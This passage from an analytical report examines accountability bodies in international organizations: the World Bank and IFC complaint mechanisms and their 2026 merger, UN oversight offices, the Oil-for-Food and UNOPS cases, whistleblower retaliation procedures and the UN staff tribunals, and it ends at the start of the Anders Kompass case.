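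That last argument is weaker than the others. Some people may use the Grievance Redress Service because the Panel is hard to reach, and if so, simpler rules would bring the Panel more cases. The CAO, which has simpler rules, had 46 open cases in the 2026 financial year, while the Panel had ten, although the IFC's business differs too much from the Bank's for a direct comparison. But more cases would be a reason to hire more investigators, and the Panel had room in its budget, which it underspent by roughly 10 to 15 percent on average between the 2022 and 2025 financial years.

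### The spread to other development banks

Other development banks soon copied the idea. The Inter-American Development Bank created a complaint mechanism in 1994 and the Asian Development Bank in 1995, and the European and African banks followed in the 2000s. Most now offer both investigations and dispute resolution. The task force collected figures on the main ones:

| Mechanism | Budget, 2026 financial year (US$ million) | Open cases | Full-time staff |
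|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank: Inspection Panel and Dispute Resolution Service | 10.2 | 14 | 21 |
| IFC and MIGA: CAO | 15.2 | 46 | 43 |
| Asian Development Bank | 3.9 | 24 | 9 |
| Inter-American Development Bank | 4.4 | 22 | 14 |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | 3.3 | 31 | 15 |
| African Development Bank | 0.9 | 24 | 10 |

The World Bank's two bodies cost the most per case, but this is weak evidence that they are inefficient. They work all over the world, so they probably spend more on travel and interpreters, and some of the other banks' open cases need only monitoring. The table is a better guide to scale. The largest of these mechanisms has only 43 people to cover all the investments of two global institutions.

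### How the IFC's board overruled the CAO

The CAO opened in 1999 and has broader powers than the Panel. Complainants can choose between an investigation and dispute resolution from the start, and the CAO does not need the board's approval to investigate. It can also open an investigation without a complaint, which the Panel cannot do. The Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* stresses that this power is valuable in countries where people are afraid to complain. The CAO makes recommendations and monitors what the IFC and its clients do afterwards.

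These powers have not prevented disputes with the IFC. In 2025 journalists found that its board had for more than a year withheld a CAO report on abuses at a rubber company in Liberia, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). Another report alleged that management had interfered with a CAO investigation into child sexual abuse at a chain of private schools in Africa. A law firm later found no intent to obstruct the CAO but concluded that the IFC should have cooperated faster and more rigorously.

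The most serious dispute began in 2022, when 18 Cambodian borrowers filed a complaint alleging predatory and deceptive lending by six microfinance lenders that the IFC had funded. In 2023 IFC management argued that the case was outside the CAO's mandate, then dropped the objection. In October 2025 the CAO reported to the board that the IFC had not followed its sustainability policy when it vetted and supervised the lenders, and that this had harmed borrowers. Management replied that the policy did not apply to microfinance.

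The board sided with management on 23 June 2026. In a statement the next day, the IFC (2026) said there had been "no policy noncompliance". The board nevertheless approved a special plan for the 18 complainants. Under the plan, the IFC will hire a facilitator to help them obtain easier repayment terms, and the CAO will monitor the results. The IFC will also support a financial ombudsman in Cambodia. In *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*, Ferretti (2026) linked her departure as head of the CAO to the board's decision.

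The board then ordered the CAO to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda, and to accept no new ones until the board had discussed the policy, according to a notice from the CAO (2026). Arna Hartmann, an academic who has worked with development banks on accountability, told ICIJ that such a decision was "unheard of".

The board adopted the sustainability policy, so it can reasonably claim the authority to interpret it, and a watchdog that could extend a policy to new areas would in effect be making policy. But the board should have settled the question in 2023, when management first raised it. By deciding only after it had read an unfavourable report, it gave future investigators reason to fear that a damaging finding would lead it to narrow their mandate. The complainants got some help, but only as an exception, so future borrowers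 cannot rely on the same treatment.

### The merger of 2026

The World Bank Group's boards approved the merger on 8 June (World Bank, 2026). The new mechanism will cover the whole Group, report directly to the boards, and have a single head for investigations, dispute resolution and advice. The Bank says it aims to simplify the process for complainants and reduce fragmentation across the Group.

There are practical reasons for a merger. The Group has already combined the staff who manage environmental and social risks, and the same team may now have to answer to different watchdogs under different rules. Three mechanisms, one of them from the African Development Bank, had to jointly mediate complaints about the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, which took considerable time and effort. For a hydroelectric project in Bhutan with money from both the World Bank and the IFC, the Board chose the Panel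 as the only watchdog but gave complainants the CAO's longer time limit. TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), an opinion piece by two advocates for affected communities, criticises that decision for denying people access to the CAO.

The World Bank Group Task Force found no crisis that required a merger. Its draft offered three options: closer cooperation between separate bodies, one body with two heads, or one body with a single head. The Inter-American Development Bank tried two heads from 2010 to 2012, and its board had to mediate the resulting conflict. The World Bank's boards chose a single head, as most of the other banks have done. In the draft's version of this model, the head would have authority over any expert panel and could decide whether to use it at all. The Inspection Panel had wanted to keep its three members and have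 their rotating chair lead the new body, but the task force considered this unworkable.

Critics object to both the process and the result. The boards published the task force's final report only after the vote, so NGOs could not check beforehand what had changed since the draft. Urgewald (2026) complained before the vote that people harmed by Bank projects were not at the centre of the consultation. Danny Bradlow, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, told the Bretton Woods Project that the investigators would be truly independent only if the boards appointed them and management had no say in their work. Down To Earth's *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints*, by legal academics who helped to establish the Panel, proposed two bodies instead, one for investigations and one for dispute resolution.

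The Bank has promised "non-regression", meaning that the new policy will not weaken existing protections. This promise is hard to interpret, because the two bodies start from different rules:

| | Inspection Panel | CAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | Two or more affected people, a Board member or the whole Board; the Board must authorise an investigation | Affected people, under simpler rules, or the CAO itself |
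| What information can it obtain? | Bank staff and records; site visits need the country's consent | IFC and MIGA records, with more confidentiality for commercial information |
| What can it impose? | Findings, with limited verification | Findings, recommendations and monitoring |
| How long does it take? | About two months to a recommendation; no fixed limit for an investigation | Over four years in the Cambodian case; no formal deadline for dispute resolution |
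| Who can overrule or abolish it? | The World Bank's Board | The boards of the IFC and MIGA |

If the new mechanism needed board approval for every investigation, the CAO's complainants would be worse off than they are now, but the Panel's would not. The task force recommended adopting the better rule where good practice is clear, and the Bank Information Center wants the new policy to at least match the CAO's. Neither proposal would have protected the Cambodian complainants, because the board rejected the findings of an investigation already conducted under the CAO's stronger rules.

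The boards had not written the new policy by July 2026, and the existing bodies continue under their own rules until the boards do. The boards have started to recruit a permanent head. According to Eurodad's *CSOs call on the World Bank Group*, more than 50 NGOs have asked for a formal role in the selection, which the CAO's policy already gives to civil society. Compass Newspaper's *Ibrahim James Pam takes acting helm at World Bank accountability office* (2026) reported that, in the meantime, the boards chose Ibrahim Pam, the Inspection Panel's chair, as acting head of the CAO from 2 August.

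## Auditors, investigators and inspectors inside the United Nations

Unlike the World Bank's complaint panels, the United Nations' auditors, investigators and inspectors mainly serve managers and member states. They can examine almost anything, but they can only recommend action.

### Who does what

The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) works inside the UN Secretariat. It audits departments, evaluates programmes and investigates staff for misconduct. The General Assembly created it in 1994, after the US Congress made payment of part of the US dues conditional on such an office.

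The Board of Auditors is the UN's external auditor. It consists of the heads of three countries' national audit offices, whose staff check the accounts of the UN and many of its funds and programmes. The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) has up to 11 inspectors, who compare how organizations across the UN system handle a shared problem, such as racism or the protection of whistleblowers. A staff of 23 supported them in 2025, according to the JIU's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

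| | OIOS | Board of Auditors | Joint Inspection Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The Secretary-General chooses its head, with the Assembly's approval, for a single five-year term | The General Assembly, for six years | The General Assembly, from candidates that member states propose, for five years, renewable once |
| Who pays? | UN budgets, plus some of the bodies it audits | The organizations it audits | The participating organizations, which share the cost |
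| Who can trigger it? | Anyone can report misconduct; OIOS chooses its own audits | It audits on a fixed cycle; the Assembly can request extra work | The inspectors choose topics, often from suggestions by governing bodies |
| What may it see? | All UN records, staff and premises | All accounts and records it considers necessary, with privileged ones on application | Any relevant document in a participating organization |
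| To whom does it report? | Managers, the Secretary-General and the Assembly | The Assembly and other governing bodies | Governing bodies and heads of organizations |
| What can it impose? | Nothing binding | Nothing binding, but it can refuse to approve the accounts | Nothing binding |
| How long does it take? | Nearly a year for an average investigation | Usually a year | Often a year or more |
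| Who can abolish it? | The Assembly | The Assembly | The Assembly |

Of these bodies, the Board of Auditors is the most independent from the Secretary-General. Its members hold posts in their home countries, and he has no say in appointing them. The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) has operational independence, but it works under his authority and helps him carry out his oversight duties. This closeness has advantages, since OIOS can open a case without waiting for the General Assembly and its staff know how the organization works.

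The JIU depends on persuasion. UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, reports that a 2019 JIU review of UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, led the programme's board to create an external oversight committee in 2022.

### From a complaint to a sanction

The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) received 1,036 reports of misconduct outside peacekeeping between July 2024 and June 2025, according to its *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025). It assigned 241 of them, or 23 percent, for investigation, referred about half to other offices or organizations, and filed most of the rest for information. Investigators interviewed witnesses and collected documents, and took 11.4 months on average to complete a case.

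OIOS sends its findings to the relevant decision-maker, often the Office of Human Resources. Officials there decide whether to bring charges, and the accused can respond to the charges. A senior official acting for the Secretary-General then decides whether misconduct occurred and, if it did, chooses a sanction, which can range from a written censure to dismissal. The staff member can challenge the sanction before the UN Dispute Tribunal, and then before the Appeals Tribunal.

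The Secretary-General therefore has discretion at several points. His officials can drop a case or choose a mild sanction, and UN rules allow but do not require him to make a culprit repay losses. In *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), the UN Dispute Tribunal cited an earlier ruling that gives the administration "broad discretion" over disciplinary measures, though the tribunal still checks that a sanction is proportionate. The Secretary-General also decides whether to waive a staff member's immunity so that a national court can try them.

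Some staff leave before the process ends. One who had falsely claimed home leave benefits resigned while OIOS was still investigating, though the UN had already recovered $31,018.62 from his pay. The procedure is also poorly suited to complaints about the Secretary-General, because OIOS works under his authority and his officials would decide what to do about its findings.

### What happens to the recommendations

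OIOS issued 794 reports with 1,314 recommendations in the year to June 2025, including its work on peacekeeping. Investigations produced 668 of these reports, though some were only notices closing a case. Outside peacekeeping, managers accepted 573 of 576 recommendations, or 99.5 percent. UN-Habitat, the UN's agency for towns and cities, refused one of the other three, saying it lacked the resources to check its partners' spending more closely. Auditors had found that some partners split contracts to avoid procurement rules and charged UN-Habitat for unrelated expenses.

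Accepting a recommendation takes a manager little effort, so the figures on what happens afterwards are more useful. OIOS closed 1,523 recommendations during the year, many of them from earlier years, and 1,000 remained open at year-end. About half of those were not yet due, but 200 had been open for more than two years. A follow-up review found that more than 70 recommendations on managing information technology had been pending for a long time.

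OIOS also closed 168 recommendations that managers had not fully implemented, most often because they were too difficult to carry out or no longer made sense. Of these, 131 dated from 2021 or earlier. OIOS reported a sharp fall in the number of very old recommendations still open, but much of that fall probably came from these closures.

The direct financial return is small. OIOS estimated that its audits identified $4.2 million in potential recoveries, and the UN recovered $125,925 of such money during the year. OIOS cost about $73 million in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Internal oversight*. These figures understate the value of OIOS, because it counts only sums it can quantify accurately and nobody knows how much fraud it deters.

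Comparable figures for the Board of Auditors and the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) are less complete. The UN Office for Project Services' *Report on the implementation of the recommendations* (2025) gives an implementation rate of 65 percent for the Board's recommendations to that office, up from 58 percent a year earlier. The JIU planned to publish figures for each organization in 2026, but the organizations supply those figures themselves.

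### Oil-for-Food: audits that managers could ignore

From 1996 to 2003 a UN programme allowed Iraq, then under sanctions, to sell oil and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and other necessities. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil. Saddam Hussein's government could choose its buyers and suppliers, and it demanded secret surcharges from the buyers and kickbacks from the suppliers.

OIOS auditors wrote more than 50 reports on the programme. They found overcharging and weak control of contractors, but the programme's managers, who received the reports, often did little about them. The Security Council, which had set up the programme, did not normally see the reports. The auditors also largely missed the main fraud. They were few, relied partly on the programme for their funding, and concentrated on field operations instead of the oil and supply contracts that headquarters handled.

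The scandal broke in January 2004, when Al-Mada, a Baghdad newspaper, published a list of people and companies that had allegedly received rights to buy Iraqi oil. In April the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, appointed an independent committee under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. OIOS could not credibly have led this inquiry, because some of the questions concerned Annan himself, whose son had worked for a company that won an inspection contract under the programme.

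Volcker's committee had its own investigators, a budget of more than $30 million and the Security Council's backing, but it could not compel outsiders to testify. In 2005 it reported that more than 2,200 companies had made about $1.8 billion in illicit payments to Iraq. It also concluded that Benon Sevan, the programme's head, had received nearly $150,000 in kickbacks, which he denied. US prosecutors charged him in 2007, after he had returned to Cyprus.

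The committee did not find enough evidence that Annan had influenced the contract, but it criticised him for failing to investigate the matter properly. It also criticised the Security Council, whose members knew that Iraq was smuggling oil outside the programme. An auditor working for the Secretary-General would have found it hard to make either criticism.

The scandal led to several reforms. The General Assembly gave member states access to internal audit reports and created the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who advise it on the work and budget of the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS). Since June 2013, OIOS has made its audit reports available 30 days after issuing them.

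### The UNOPS loans

UNOPS builds infrastructure and buys supplies for governments and other UN bodies, and is funded by the fees they pay. It had built up a large reserve from these fees, and its leaders used part of it for S3i, an investment initiative meant to finance affordable housing and renewable energy. They put $58.8 million into companies connected to one British businessman, David Kendrick. UNOPS's chief financial officer later told the Dispute Tribunal that no houses were built.

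Vitaly Vanshelboim, who ran S3i, had private financial dealings with Kendrick from July 2017. These included a tennis sponsorship for his son and an interest-free loan facility of up to $500,000 a year. The UN valued the benefits to him and his family at more than $3.1 million. Vanshelboim admitted that he had not disclosed the arrangements but argued that they did not cause the losses, because a committee had reviewed the investments and Grete Faremo, the head of UNOPS, had approved them.

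The tribunal rejected this defence. Vanshelboim supervised most of the committee's members, few of whom knew how to assess such investments. Several told OIOS that he had put them under extreme time pressure. Faremo told investigators that she had trusted him. UNOPS therefore had the required approvals on paper, but the people who gave them relied on Vanshelboim, whose proposals they were meant to check.

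Some people inside UNOPS had doubts long before the public heard about them. In March 2019 Vanshelboim wrote a note denying that he knew of any conflict of interest involving one of Kendrick's companies, which suggests that someone had raised the question. UNOPS's senior leaders started audits in 2021, and Vanshelboim went on administrative leave that year, according to Reuters' *Spanish court orders ex-UN official extradited to US in bribery case* (2025).

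But a KPMG review found that the whistleblowing system was not working, because staff feared retaliation and did not trust it to keep complaints confidential, according to Devex's *Review slams culture of fear, potential fraud, other failings at UNOPS*.

The public learned of the losses in spring 2022 from the blog of Mukesh Kapila, a former UN official, and from Devex, a news site about international development. Faremo resigned that May, and the Board of Auditors' recommendations on S3i appeared only in September. The Board has given UNOPS a clean audit opinion every year since 2012, including the years in which UNOPS made and lost the investments. A clean opinion means that the accounts fairly describe an organization's finances, not that the organization invested its money sensibly.

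The UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023, five and a half years after his dealings with Kendrick began. In October 2024 the tribunal upheld a fine of a year's net pay and held him liable for $58.8 million. The UN had claimed $63.6 million, but the judges excluded interest and fees on loans it would never have made had it known about the conflict of interest. A year later his appeal was still pending, and a Spanish court had ordered his extradition to the United States on bribery and other charges, according to Lynch (2025), in *Former UN official awaits extradition to US on bribery charge*.

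Lynch also reported that the UN had recovered just over $6 million. This is probably the $6,156,778 that Kendrick's companies paid in 2021, before they defaulted. The UN counted that payment towards the interest and fees they owed. If this is the same money, the UN had recovered none of the original $58.8 million by October 2025. Few former officials could repay such a sum themselves.

Reforming UNOPS has proved easier than getting the money back. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Irregularities in UNOPS' S3i initiative* (2025) reports that UNOPS had carried out about 96 percent of the recommendations from two outside reviews. The other two recommendations concerned recovering the money, an effort that will run until the end of 2027. UNOPS's board also told it to return $123.8 million in surplus fees to donors, but that money came from UNOPS's reserves, not from the borrowers.

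The boards of UNOPS and several other UN bodies asked the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) to review how well the boards oversaw their organizations, and it reported in 2023. This was a sensible use of the JIU, since the boards needed an outside opinion on their own failings, but the review came after the loss at UNOPS.

### Independence on a shrinking budget

The Secretary-General proposes most of OIOS's budget and the General Assembly approves it, so both can affect how much OIOS investigates without interfering in any individual case. A 2023 review found critical gaps in OIOS's investigative staff. The Assembly approved more posts, but hiring restrictions left most of them unfilled in mid-2025.

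Further cuts came with UN80, the Secretary-General's programme of savings and reforms. The UN Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Proposed budget of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2026) reports that the number of OIOS posts funded by the peacekeeping support account fell from 148 to 127, with 129 proposed for the year from July 2026. OIOS expected to complete 41 peacekeeping audits that year, compared with 48 if it had been fully staffed. Its investigators received a record 2,051 cases in 2025, up from 1,765 two years earlier. They had cut the average time to complete a case to 10.6 months, but the backlog was still growing.

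OIOS says that no "inappropriate limitations of scope" impeded its work or independence in the year to June 2025. This is plausible, since other departments also lost money, so the cuts do not look like retaliation, and OIOS complained openly about its unfilled posts in the same report. But its statement covers only interference with what it may examine, and having too few auditors also forces an office to leave things unexamined.

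In 2026 OIOS is also directing some audits away from departments that UN80 is about to merge or restructure, to give them time to carry out the changes, and it plans to return in 2027. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee warned that these departments could face new or greater risks during the transition. It also feared that a shortage of investigators could weaken accountability across the UN. The committee still supported the reduced budget. Had it objected, it could only have advised the Assembly to reject the budget.

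OIOS still relies partly on funding from bodies it audits, the weakness that hampered the Oil-for-Food audits. About a fifth of its planned budget for 2026 came from outside the UN's assessed budgets, including some from audited bodies such as the UN's refugee agency.

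## Whistleblower channels and tribunals for international staff

Auditors and investigators depend on staff who are willing to report what they have seen. In 2016 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) concluded that whistleblowing uncovered more fraud and corruption in the UN system than all other methods combined, according to Maslen's *Whistleblower protection at the United Nations* (2021), written for the anti-corruption NGO Transparency International. But whistleblowers risk their careers, and those in international organizations must usually rely on their employer to protect them.

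### Why national law rarely helps

A UN accountant in New York who is fired for reporting fraud generally cannot sue her employer or complain to a government agency, as an accountant at a private company there usually can. The UN's immunity blocks the lawsuit, and its staff work under UN regulations instead of local employment law. The manager who fired her normally has immunity too, for anything he did in his official role. FICSA, a federation of international civil servants' associations, warns that international organizations do not always protect whistleblowers as well as national law does.

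The usual argument for immunity applies to staff too, since a host government that controlled their terms of employment could put pressure on them. But immunity leaves the organization as employer, rule-maker and judge. Amerasinghe recalls in *And what about international civil servants?* that the Secretary-General made the final decision in disputes with staff during the UN's first years. The UN had no staff tribunal until 1949.

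Organizations also have a self-interested reason to offer staff a fair hearing, because national judges may be less willing to respect an organization's immunity if its staff have no alternative to national courts. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that German courts could refuse to hear two workers' claims against the European Space Agency, partly because the agency had its own appeals board.

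### How the UN procedure works

The UN's rules on retaliation come from a bulletin that Secretary-General António Guterres issued in January 2017, *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (United Nations, 2017). A revised version that November, published in French as *Protection contre les représailles des personnes qui signalent des manquements* (United Nations, 2017), extended them to consultants and individual contractors. The procedure has seven steps:

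1. Someone who works for the UN reports misconduct or cooperates with an audit or investigation. Reports can go to the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the head of human resources or the head of a department. A report must come within six years of learning about the misconduct, be in good faith and include enough evidence to support a reasonable belief. Spreading rumours earns no protection.
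2. If OIOS thinks the person is at risk, it can alert the UN Ethics Office, provided the person agrees. The Ethics Office may then ask senior managers to monitor the situation.
3. Anyone who believes they have suffered retaliation can ask the Ethics Office for protection within six months.
4. The Ethics Office aims to decide within 30 days of receiving all the information whether there is a prima facie case. This means enough evidence to suggest that the person's report contributed to the retaliation.
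5. If there is a prima facie case, OIOS investigates and aims to finish within 120 days. Meanwhile, the Ethics Office can recommend that the Secretary-General suspend the disputed measure, reassign the complainant or grant leave on full pay.
6. The Ethics Office reviews the investigation report and decides whether retaliation occurred.
7. If it did, the Ethics Office recommends a remedy to the head of the department, who has 30 days to reply. The remedy might be to reverse the decision, reinstate the complainant or transfer the retaliator. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Ethics Office can turn to the Secretary-General, who also has 30 days.

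These periods add up to 210 days, not counting the time needed to collect documents or review the investigation report. All UN offices must give the Ethics Office the records it requests, except medical files, which require the staff member's consent, and confidential OIOS records.

The most valuable protection is that the UN bears the burden of proof. Suppose a manager decides not to renew the contract of an accountant who has reported a fake invoice. She would normally find it hard to prove his motive. Under the retaliation policy, the UN has to show by clear and convincing evidence either that it would have ended her contract anyway, perhaps because her project had run out of money, or that nobody meant to punish her. If it cannot show either, the Ethics Office must conclude that there was retaliation.

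The remedies are weaker because the Ethics Office can only recommend them. For consultants and contractors, it cannot recommend reinstatement or an extension beyond the original end date of their contract, so a manager who wants to get rid of a troublesome consultant can often wait for the contract to expire.

### Disagreement, and going outside the UN

The policy protects people who report misconduct, not everyone who speaks up. In an article for UN Today, the Ethics Office gives the example of a man who corrects his supervisor at an important meeting. The embarrassed supervisor then refuses to approve his annual leave. This may be an abuse of authority, but the man has not reported misconduct, so he has to complain under a separate policy without the stronger burden of proof.

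The Ethics Office argues that covering such cases would extend the special burden of proof to ordinary workplace disputes and undermine its purpose. That is a fair point, but reports of misconduct are hard to separate from such disputes in practice. An official who objects to a risky investment may have no evidence that anyone has broken a rule. A scientist may dispute an organization's findings, as two former inspectors did over an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, without being able to call them misconduct.

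Staff who take their evidence to a journalist or a government can also receive protection, but they have to meet three conditions:

- They had to go outside to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or violations of national or international law.
- They could not use internal channels. They had reason to expect retaliation from the person they would have had to report to, that person was likely to hide or destroy evidence, or the UN had failed to tell them in writing within six months what was happening with an earlier report.
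- They accepted no payment or other benefit for the disclosure.

The first two conditions leave a lot to judgment, and the whistleblower has to decide whether a disclosure qualifies before anyone can confirm it. An official who guesses wrong may face discipline for revealing internal information. These conditions limit careless leaks, which matters when a file names victims or informants. But a cautious official will probably wait the full six months, while the misconduct may continue.

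### What the Joint Inspection Unit found in 2018

The most thorough study of whistleblowing in the UN system is *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (2018), by the JIU inspectors Cronin and Afifi. They examined 23 policies covering 28 organizations, surveyed staff across the system and interviewed more than 400 people, including 17 who had reported misconduct and retaliation.

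Each organization's whistleblower policy was rated on 22 indicators under five criteria: reporting misconduct, protection against retaliation, support for complainants, investigations, and clarity. The policies fully met 58.3 percent of the indicators, and none met all five criteria. Only one organization fully met the criterion on investigations. Most of the others had no firm deadlines for investigating misconduct or no provision for passing a case to an outside investigator.

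In the staff survey, 45 percent of respondents said they had witnessed misconduct in the previous five years, but only 47 percent of those witnesses had reported it. The inspectors compared this with an international survey in which a median of 59 percent of public- and private-sector employees reported what they had seen. Of the UN staff who had reported misconduct or helped with an oversight inquiry, 12.8 percent said they had suffered retaliation, and 40 percent of that group reported the retaliation.

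These survey percentages suggest that official figures miss much of the retaliation against staff who report misconduct. If 1,000 staff witness misconduct, about 470 report it, 60 suffer retaliation and 24 report the retaliation. This estimate is rough because people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey. In the official data, 18 organizations recorded only 278 reports of retaliation between 2012 and 2016, investigated 62 and confirmed 20.

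Staff were especially exposed to retaliation when they accused someone senior. In the individual cases the inspectors studied, all but one of those who had reported a superior suffered retaliation, and more than half resigned or lost their contracts. Three others had reported someone at their own level or below, and all three still worked for their organizations. Nearly a quarter of the cases had begun as disagreements over policy or procedure, which the retaliation rules do not cover.

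The inspectors also worried about the independence of the people who handled complaints. The ethics officer was also the head of oversight at the International Maritime Organization and the ombudsman at the Food and Agriculture Organization. Some organizations ignored the stronger burden of proof they had written into their policies.

Cronin and Afifi made 11 recommendations, most with a deadline of 2020. They wanted governing bodies to create separate channels for complaints about the head of an organization, and they wanted organizations to set up an independent appeal for staff whose retaliation complaints fail at the first stage. They also called for anonymous reporting, training for supervisors and public annual reports on the outcome of cases.

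### What has changed since

The UN Secretariat already had one of the newer policies when the review appeared, and has kept it. The UN Ethics Office's *Documents and Resources* still lists the November 2017 version, although the Secretary-General has to review the policy every year. The main formal change, which concerns independence, is that the Ethics Office now presents its annual report directly to the General Assembly. Earlier reports came from the Secretary-General.

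Staff are also using the system more. The UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) gives these figures on retaliation:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 |
| Completed preliminary reviews | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 |
| Prima facie cases | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Findings of retaliation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

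Most enquiries are requests for advice. Of the 284 in 2025, 72 led the Ethics Office to open a preliminary review. The increase may mean that staff trust the office more, that they face more retaliation, or that more of them know where to go. More encouragingly, OIOS now regularly alerts the Ethics Office to people at risk. It made 10 such referrals in 2025 and none in 2021 or 2022.

Few retaliation complaints succeed. Over the five years, the Ethics Office completed 223 preliminary reviews, found 39 prima facie cases and confirmed retaliation in 14, or about 6 percent of the reviews. That is close to the 7 percent of reports that organizations confirmed between 2012 and 2016, though the two sets of figures count cases differently. Some complainants have not reported misconduct and others have lost a job for unrelated reasons, so the low rate does not prove that the Ethics Office is too strict.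 Complaints that reach an investigation succeed much more often. In 2025, the Ethics Office received ten investigation reports and found retaliation in five of those cases.

Even successful complainants may have to wait a long time. Three of the five findings in 2025 concerned cases that began in 2023, so those complainants waited at least a year. The Ethics Office says it completed every preliminary review within 30 days of receiving all the information, but it had 23 reviews under way at the end of the year, up from five a year earlier. It has 12 posts and serves about 46,800 people.

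A complainant who fails at the preliminary stage can now ask the alternate chair of the UN's Ethics Panel to review the decision. The panel consists of the heads of the UN ethics offices. In 2025 the alternate chair handled 28 of these requests, upheld the Ethics Office in 17 and overruled it in two. Most of the rest were still pending. The Ethics Office's director, who chairs the panel, reviews the other offices' decisions and overturned four of ten. Panel members therefore review each other's work. This is inexpensive and the reviewers are well informed, but it is a poor substitute for an outside appeal.

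Small ethics offices are also fragile. For the first half of 2025, the alternate chair was the ethics adviser at UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality. Her office had one other staff member, on a temporary contract. She left on 1 July, while management was still reviewing how to organise the ethics function, according to UN Women (2026).

### The UN's two tribunals

Staff who want a binding decision must go to an administrative tribunal. In 2009 the UN replaced its old tribunal with the UN Dispute Tribunal, which hears cases first, and the UN Appeals Tribunal, which reviews its judgments. Before going to the Dispute Tribunal, staff must usually ask management, within 60 days, to reconsider the decision.

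According to the United Nations' *Who Can File An Application With The UN Dispute Tribunal*, only current and former staff, and people acting for those who have died or are incapacitated, can file. Interns and independent contractors cannot. This excludes much of the workforce, since Cronin and Afifi found that about 45 percent of people working in the UN system were not formally staff. A contractor can ask the Ethics Office for protection but cannot ask a UN judge to enforce its recommendation.

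Under the Dispute Tribunal's statute (United Nations, 2023), staff can challenge disciplinary measures and decisions that they say break their contracts or terms of employment. They can also ask the tribunal to enforce a settlement reached through mediation. But the tribunal hears cases against the Secretary-General as the UN's chief administrator. It does not conduct a general inquiry into the misconduct that a whistleblower reported, so an official might prove that her dismissal was unlawful without getting a ruling on the fraud she discovered.

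A judge can cancel an unlawful decision. But if the decision concerned an appointment, promotion or dismissal, the judge must also set a sum that the UN may pay instead, according to the statute as quoted in the UN Dispute Tribunal's *UNDT/2022/025* (2022). That sum and any compensation for harm together normally cannot exceed two years' net base salary. A judge can award more in exceptional cases but must explain why. Neither tribunal can award punitive damages.

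A tribunal ordered the World Meteorological Organization to reverse its unlawful dismissal of an official named Angioli Rolli or pay him up to two years' salary. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2023-UNAT-1346* (2023) records that both sides appealed over the remedy. The Dispute Tribunal offered a similar choice after the UN abolished the post of a senior official named Nega without making a proper effort to find him another. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *2023-UNAT-1393* (2023) describes the two years' salary set in his case as the maximum allowed.

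The option to pay compensation instead of reinstating someone makes sense when the post no longer exists or colleagues can no longer work together, but an organization can also use it to avoid taking back a whistleblower. An official with a net base salary of $90,000 would normally receive at most $180,000, even if she had expected to work for another 15 years. The limit excludes the cost-of-living supplement, which makes up a large part of many salaries in New York and Geneva. The organization pays the compensation with member states' money, and the manager who retaliated may pay nothing.

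### The ILO Tribunal, and who controls the judges

Many organizations outside the UN Secretariat use the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO). It began as the League of Nations' tribunal in 1927 and now serves about 60 organizations, including the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization. The tribunal works mainly from written submissions, rarely holds hearings and allows no appeal. It can cancel a decision or, if that is impossible or inadvisable, award compensation. Its statute does not cap compensation at two years' salary.

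Staff who complained of retaliation won 66 percent of their tribunal cases, according to Cronin and Afifi. All of those cases came from organizations without an independent appeal for failed retaliation complaints. Cronin and Afifi saw this as evidence that such appeals are needed, and they are probably right, although staff with strong cases are also more likely to go to a tribunal.

Rulings can take years. In March 2021 the new head of the World Trade Organization gave notice to several of her deputies, and two of them took a claim for further termination benefits to the ILO Tribunal. Third World Network, a research and advocacy group, reported the ruling in 2026. Such a delay is an annoyance for well-paid officials disputing a few months' benefits, but it could be disastrous for someone who has lost a work visa along with a job.

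Member states do not usually interfere with individual judgments. In 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly had no right to refuse to pay compensation that the UN's tribunal had awarded to staff. The Secretary-General had dismissed these staff during a US campaign against suspected communists. But the Assembly can change the law for future cases. It has amended the Dispute Tribunal's statute five times since 2008, according to the United Nations, and it abolished the previous tribunal.

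| | UN Ethics Office | UN tribunals | ILO Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | Staff, interns, volunteers, contractors and consultants | Current and former staff, or people acting for them | Staff of organizations that accept its jurisdiction |
| What information can it obtain? | Almost all UN records | Evidence that the parties submit or the judges order | Mainly written evidence from the parties |
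| What can it impose? | Recommendations | Binding orders, though the UN can often pay instead | Binding orders or compensation |
| How long does it take? | About seven months on paper, sometimes much longer | Months or years, plus any appeal | Often more than a year |
| Who can overrule or abolish it? | The Secretary-General can reject its recommendations; the Assembly can abolish it | The Assembly, by changing the statutes | The ILO's member states control its statute; organizations can withdraw |

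### Anders Kompass

In July 2014 Anders Kompass, a Swedish director at the UN human rights office in Geneva, gave French diplomats an internal report from the Central African Republic. In it, boys described sexual abuse by French soldiers near a camp for displaced people in Bangui. The soldiers were peacekeepers with a Security Council mandate, but they served under French command, so only France could prosecute them. French authorities opened an investigation within weeks.

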